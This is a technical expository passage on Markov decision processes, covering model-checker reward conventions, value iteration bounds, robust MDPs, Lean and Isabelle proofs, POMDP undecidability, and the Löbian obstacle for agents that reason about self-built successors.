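Programs called *probabilistic model checkers*, such as PRISM and Storm, automate these calculations. The user describes an MDP in a modelling language and then asks a question in a formal notation. For example,

`Rmax=? [ F "over" ]`

asks for the highest expected reward that any policy can collect before reaching a state labelled "over". The letter R stands for reward, and F means that the state is reached at some point in the future.

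The definition of this quantity must specify what happens if the robot never reaches such a state. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, list three conventions. A history that misses the goal can count as infinite, count as 0, or keep the reward it has collected. Suppose "over" means that the robot has completed two hours, so a robot that breaks down never gets there. The model pays the reward of 2 when the robot arrives safely. FAR-FAR then has three different values:

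| A history that misses the goal counts as | Value of FAR-FAR |
|---|---|
| the reward collected | 0.81 × 4 + 0.09 × 2 = 3.42 |
| 0 | 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 |
| infinite | infinite |

PRISM uses the infinite convention. This makes sense when the user wants to minimize costs, because a policy that might never reach its goal gets the worst possible score. When the numbers are rewards, such a policy gets the best possible score. Suilen and colleagues describe how PRISM's preprocessing assigns an infinite maximum to every state from which some policy may miss the goal. For the question above, PRISM would therefore return infinity for the two-hour robot, because it might break down. The designer can get 3.42 by also labelling the broken state "over".

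Model checkers often calculate the answer by *value iteration*. They start with an estimate of 0 for each state and repeatedly apply the Bellman equation until the estimates hardly change. But small changes don't guarantee that the estimates are close to the true values. Suppose a robot keeps trying to start a faulty motor until it succeeds, which earns a reward of 1. Each attempt succeeds with probability one in ten million. Since the robot can try forever, the true value is 1. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000001. A program that stops when estimates change by less than a millionth would stop there and report that estimate.

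A reliable program also calculates upper bounds and stops only when the upper and lower bounds are close together. However, an upper bound may never fall to the true value. In an example from Meggendorfer and colleagues, an agent can either leave, which earns 1, or stay where it is, which earns nothing. The true value is 1. If the upper bound starts at 5, staying appears to be worth 5 because the agent can still expect 5 afterwards, so the bound never falls. As in the waiting robot example, the expected reward never arrives. To fix this, the program finds all groups of states in which an agent can circulate forever without reward, merges each group into one state, and removes the option of staying.

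### Robust models with guaranteed precision

Meggendorfer and colleagues extend this method to robust MDPs, where nature chooses the probabilities from a set. Earlier methods rewrote the model as a game in which nature's moves are the corners of the set. When each probability has its own range, the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states.

Their program finds the worst case without listing the corners. For example, an action might lead to states worth 0, 1 and 4, with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, and 0.3 and 0.7, respectively. The program starts with the three minimums, which add up to 0.6, and gives the remaining 0.4 to the worst states first. The state worth 0 gets 0.3, which brings it to its limit, and the state worth 1 gets the last 0.1. This makes the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the worst-case expected value is 0.3 ×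 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.5.

The main guarantee assumes *constant support*: nature can change the probabilities of an action's outcomes but not which outcomes are possible. For example, *b* can range from 0.1 to 0.4 but not from 0 to 0.4. The assumption excludes cases in which the value jumps. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, destroys the robot with probability *p*², and otherwise changes nothing. If the robot keeps trying, it eventually succeeds with probability 1/(1 + *p*), which approaches 1 as *p* shrinks. At *p* = 0, however, it never succeeds, so an environment that chooses *p* to maximize the robot's probability of success has no best choice.

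Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that when the sets are closed and (s,a)-rectangular and have constant support, the agent and nature both have optimal policies that depend only on the current state. The optimal value is then the same whether nature chooses its probabilities once or anew at every visit to a state.

They tested the program on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory, at a precision of one millionth. In the "frozen lake" problem, a simulated agent crosses a slippery grid. On a version with uncertain probabilities, 22,500 states and 90,000 actions, their program took 52 seconds and PRISM took 25. On a model of a data-transmission protocol with 217,155 states, their program took 88 seconds and PRISM took 40. Their program was faster on the other two models in this comparison, taking 78 seconds against PRISM's 111 and 60 against 68. PRISM does less computation because it does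 not guarantee the precision of its results.

For long-run average reward, the differences were larger. On a 100 × 100 lake, the new program took 12 seconds, while the only competing method that supports this version of the problem hadn't finished after 15 minutes. The implementations may explain part of that gap, since the competing program is written in Python and requires an explicit list of corners. The new program also solved some models with more than a million states in under a minute.

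### Machine-checked proofs

A model checker can contain programming errors, and so can a proof on paper. A *proof assistant* such as Isabelle, Coq or Lean reduces this risk by checking every step of a proof with a small, trusted program. In Lean, the comparison between FAR-NEAR and NEAR-FAR takes one line:

`example (b : ℚ) (h : 0 < b) : 3 - 3*b < 3 - 2*b := by linarith`

The line expresses the claim that 3 − 3*b* is less than 3 − 2*b* for every positive rational number *b*. The command `linarith` finds the proof and Lean checks it. This proves only the arithmetic. Proving that the two plans have these values also requires defining policies, histories and expected reward in Lean.

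Several projects have built such definitions. Johannes Hölzl developed the theory of Markov chains and MDPs in Isabelle, starting from measure theory. In 2021, the CertRL project proved in Coq that value iteration and policy iteration converge for discounted rewards. Policy iteration repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it. Maximilian Schäffeler and Mohammad Abdulaziz used Isabelle to produce executable MDP solvers with machine-checked proofs of correctness. In 2025, Shangtong Zhang proved in Lean that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates each action's future reward from experience, converges.

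These proofs derive a value from a model, but they can't establish the model's assumptions, such as that a real robot breaks down on one trip in ten.

### What computers can and cannot decide

How hard it is to find the best policy depends on what the agent can see and how long it lives.

For a known MDP with finitely many states and actions, the problem is tractable. Suilen and colleagues note that one can write it as a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time for discounted reward and for reward until a goal. In the discounted case, one looks for the smallest numbers *V*(*s*) that satisfy

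$$V(s)\ge R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\quad\text{for every state }s\text{ and action }a.$$

"Polynomial" refers to the number of states, which can itself be huge. A robot described by 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states.

If the agent cannot see the state, the best action may depend on everything it has observed. After 20 cycles with two possible observations each, there are about a million observation histories. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that the finite-horizon problem for POMDPs is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. A computer can solve it with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

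Without a fixed horizon, the problem becomes undecidable, even when the model is finite and all its probabilities are known. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. They proved the same for whether some policy's total, discounted or average reward exceeds a threshold.

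For discounted reward, undecidability matters less in practice. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, rewards after the first 110 cycles add less than 0.0001 to the total. An algorithm can therefore calculate the best value to within 0.0001 by solving a finite problem. It may fail only at deciding whether the best value is above a threshold or exactly equal to it.

A universal agent faces a further obstacle because it isn't given a model of its environment and considers every environment that a program can describe. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not even *limit-computable*, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses about AIXI's next action that is sure to settle eventually on the right one. Such a program exists if one accepts an action whose value is within some small ε of the best, but nobody can tell when its guesses have settled.

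Partial observability has an equally large effect on robust models. In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) study goals that are conditions on an infinite history, such as reaching a target or forever avoiding a danger. They prove that an efficient program can translate a robust POMDP into a game between two players who may both have limited information, or such a game into a robust POMDP.

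Translating a robust POMDP into a game makes nature the agent's opponent, who picks corner points of the sets of distributions. The opponent can produce any distribution in a set by randomizing among its corners. Translating a game into a robust POMDP is harder, because the opponent in a game may observe something between the agent's action and its own move, whereas nature in a robust POMDP responds to the action immediately. Latha and colleagues solve this by adding a dummy state before each of the opponent's moves, so that the observation arrives one step earlier.

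Known results about games then carry over. For the goal of reaching a target, they are:

| Can the agent guarantee that it reaches the target | Agent and nature see the state | Only nature sees it | Neither fully sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| in every possible history? | linear time | exponential time | exponential time |
| with probability 1? | linear time | exponential time | open |
| with probability as close to 1 as desired? | linear time | undecidable | undecidable |
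| with at least a given probability? | in NP and coNP | undecidable | undecidable |

If a problem is in NP and coNP, both "yes" and "no" answers have short, easily checked proofs, but there may be no fast way to find them. The results assume finite models, (s,a)-rectangular sets, and an explicit list of each set's corners.

The paper doesn't treat rewards, but the undecidability result in its last row extends to them. If an agent receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the target and nothing otherwise, its expected total reward equals its probability of reaching the target. It is therefore undecidable whether a robust POMDP permits a given worst-case total reward when the horizon has no limit.

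### An agent that reasons about its successor

A machine that rewrites itself has to prove claims about the future reward of a program that may go on proving things and rewriting itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study this situation using a simple agent with a safe default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggested action only if it comes with a proof, in a formal theory *T*, that the action's expected utility is at least that of the default.

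Suppose the agent considers creating a successor with the same design. It would like to argue as follows. The successor will either take its default action or find a proof that another action is at least as good. In the second case, the other action really is at least as good, so the successor will never do worse than its default.

The argument relies on a step from "the successor has proved it" to "it is true". The designers may accept this step because they trust *T*, but the agent can accept it only if *T* itself proves statements of the form "if *T* proves φ, then φ". By *Löb's theorem*, *T* can prove such a statement only if it already proves φ. This holds for any theory that contains basic arithmetic and can check its own proofs.

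The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", and let ψ be the sentence "if *T* proves ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose *T* proves ψ. Because *T* can check proofs, it also proves the statement "*T* proves ψ". Together with ψ, this gives φ. So if *T* proves ψ, then *T* proves φ.
2. Step 1 is simple enough for *T* to carry out itself. So *T* proves "if *T* proves ψ, then *T* proves φ".
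3. By assumption, *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ". Together with step 2, *T* proves "if *T* proves ψ, then φ".
4. That statement is ψ. So *T* proves ψ, and by step 1 it also proves φ.

These steps work for any statement φ. If *T* proved, for every φ, that φ is true whenever *T* proves it, then *T* would prove "0 = 1" and be inconsistent. *T* would also prove "every action the successor might take is at least as good as its default", and therefore that driving off the cliff is as good as NEAR. If *T* does not prove that its own theorems are true, the agent cannot use this argument to justify even an obviously harmless successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Löbian obstacle*, a term from earlier work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

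They also give an informal example that doesn't depend on the details of logic. An agent wants somebody to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or leave everything as it is. It reasons that if it waits, then in the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

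This *procrastination paradox* has the same structure as the waiting robot's promise of 5, since each step relies on the next for its justification. An agent that uses standard set theory, which doesn't prove its own soundness, cannot justify the delay in this way, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore also protects the agent from the paradox, and a remedy for the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system which replaced proofs with probabilities to avoid the obstacle had almost the same paradox.

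### What this means for Gödel machines

Fallenstein and Soares consider their design very similar to a Gödel machine. It becomes essentially the same if the default is to keep the same proof-checking design in later steps. They warn that this makes it very difficult for the suggesting component to ever prove its target theorem.

Schmidhuber considers it one of the design's most important features that a proof of a target theorem also covers all the later rewrites that the present one affects. Such a proof therefore requires information about rewrites the machine hasn't found yet. The only information available is that they will come with proofs, and the machine cannot conclude from this that they will be good.

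This difficulty affects even Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of the proof searcher. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are useful, so the machine needs some other reason to expect useful ones. The difficulty does not arise if the new program stops searching for proofs. For example, a machine that replaces itself with a program that only sends the robot FAR twice can calculate the 3.42 directly.

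### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy uses a series of theories. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be standard set theory, and let each later theory add the axiom that the one before it proves only true statements. An agent that uses *T*<sub>7</sub> can trust a successor that uses *T*<sub>6</sub>, which can trust one that uses *T*<sub>5</sub>. After seven rewrites the agent has reached *T*<sub>0</sub> and cannot justify another rewrite this way. Fallenstein and Soares don't find this remedy satisfactory.

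They consider another result more promising. There is an infinite series of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory trusts the *next* one, so the agent never runs out of theories. The trust is limited to statements that a program can check one time step at a time, such as "at every time *t*, the robot has not driven off the cliff". If such a statement is false, the robot's behaviour up to some finite time refutes it. "The button will get pressed eventually" is not of this kind, because no finite period of waiting refutes it.

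Discounted future reward can be put into the permitted form. Let the reward in each cycle lie between 0 and 1, and let the weights γ<sub>*t*</sub> have a finite sum. The claim that a new program with rewards *r<sub>t</sub>* is worth at least as much as the default with rewards *d<sub>t</sub>* is equivalent to

$$\sum_{t\le m}\gamma_t\,r_t+\sum_{t>m}\gamma_t\;\ge\;\sum_{t\le n}\gamma_t\,d_t\quad\text{for all }m\text{ and }n,$$

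where *r<sub>t</sub>* and *d<sub>t</sub>* are expected rewards. The left side gives the new program the highest possible reward in every cycle after *m*, and the right side gives the default nothing after *n*. If the claim is false, the inequality fails for some *m* and *n*.

Suppose the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the new program earns 0.9 per cycle, and the default earns 1. After four cycles, the new program has a weighted total of 0.84, and even the highest possible rewards from then on would raise it only to 0.91. The default already has 0.94, so the claim that the new program is at least as good is false.

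An agent that compares discounted rewards in this way can justify an unlimited series of rewrites if a program can compute the weights and expected rewards as exact fractions. The method doesn't extend to undiscounted sums over an infinite lifetime, because future rewards can always outweigh those already received.
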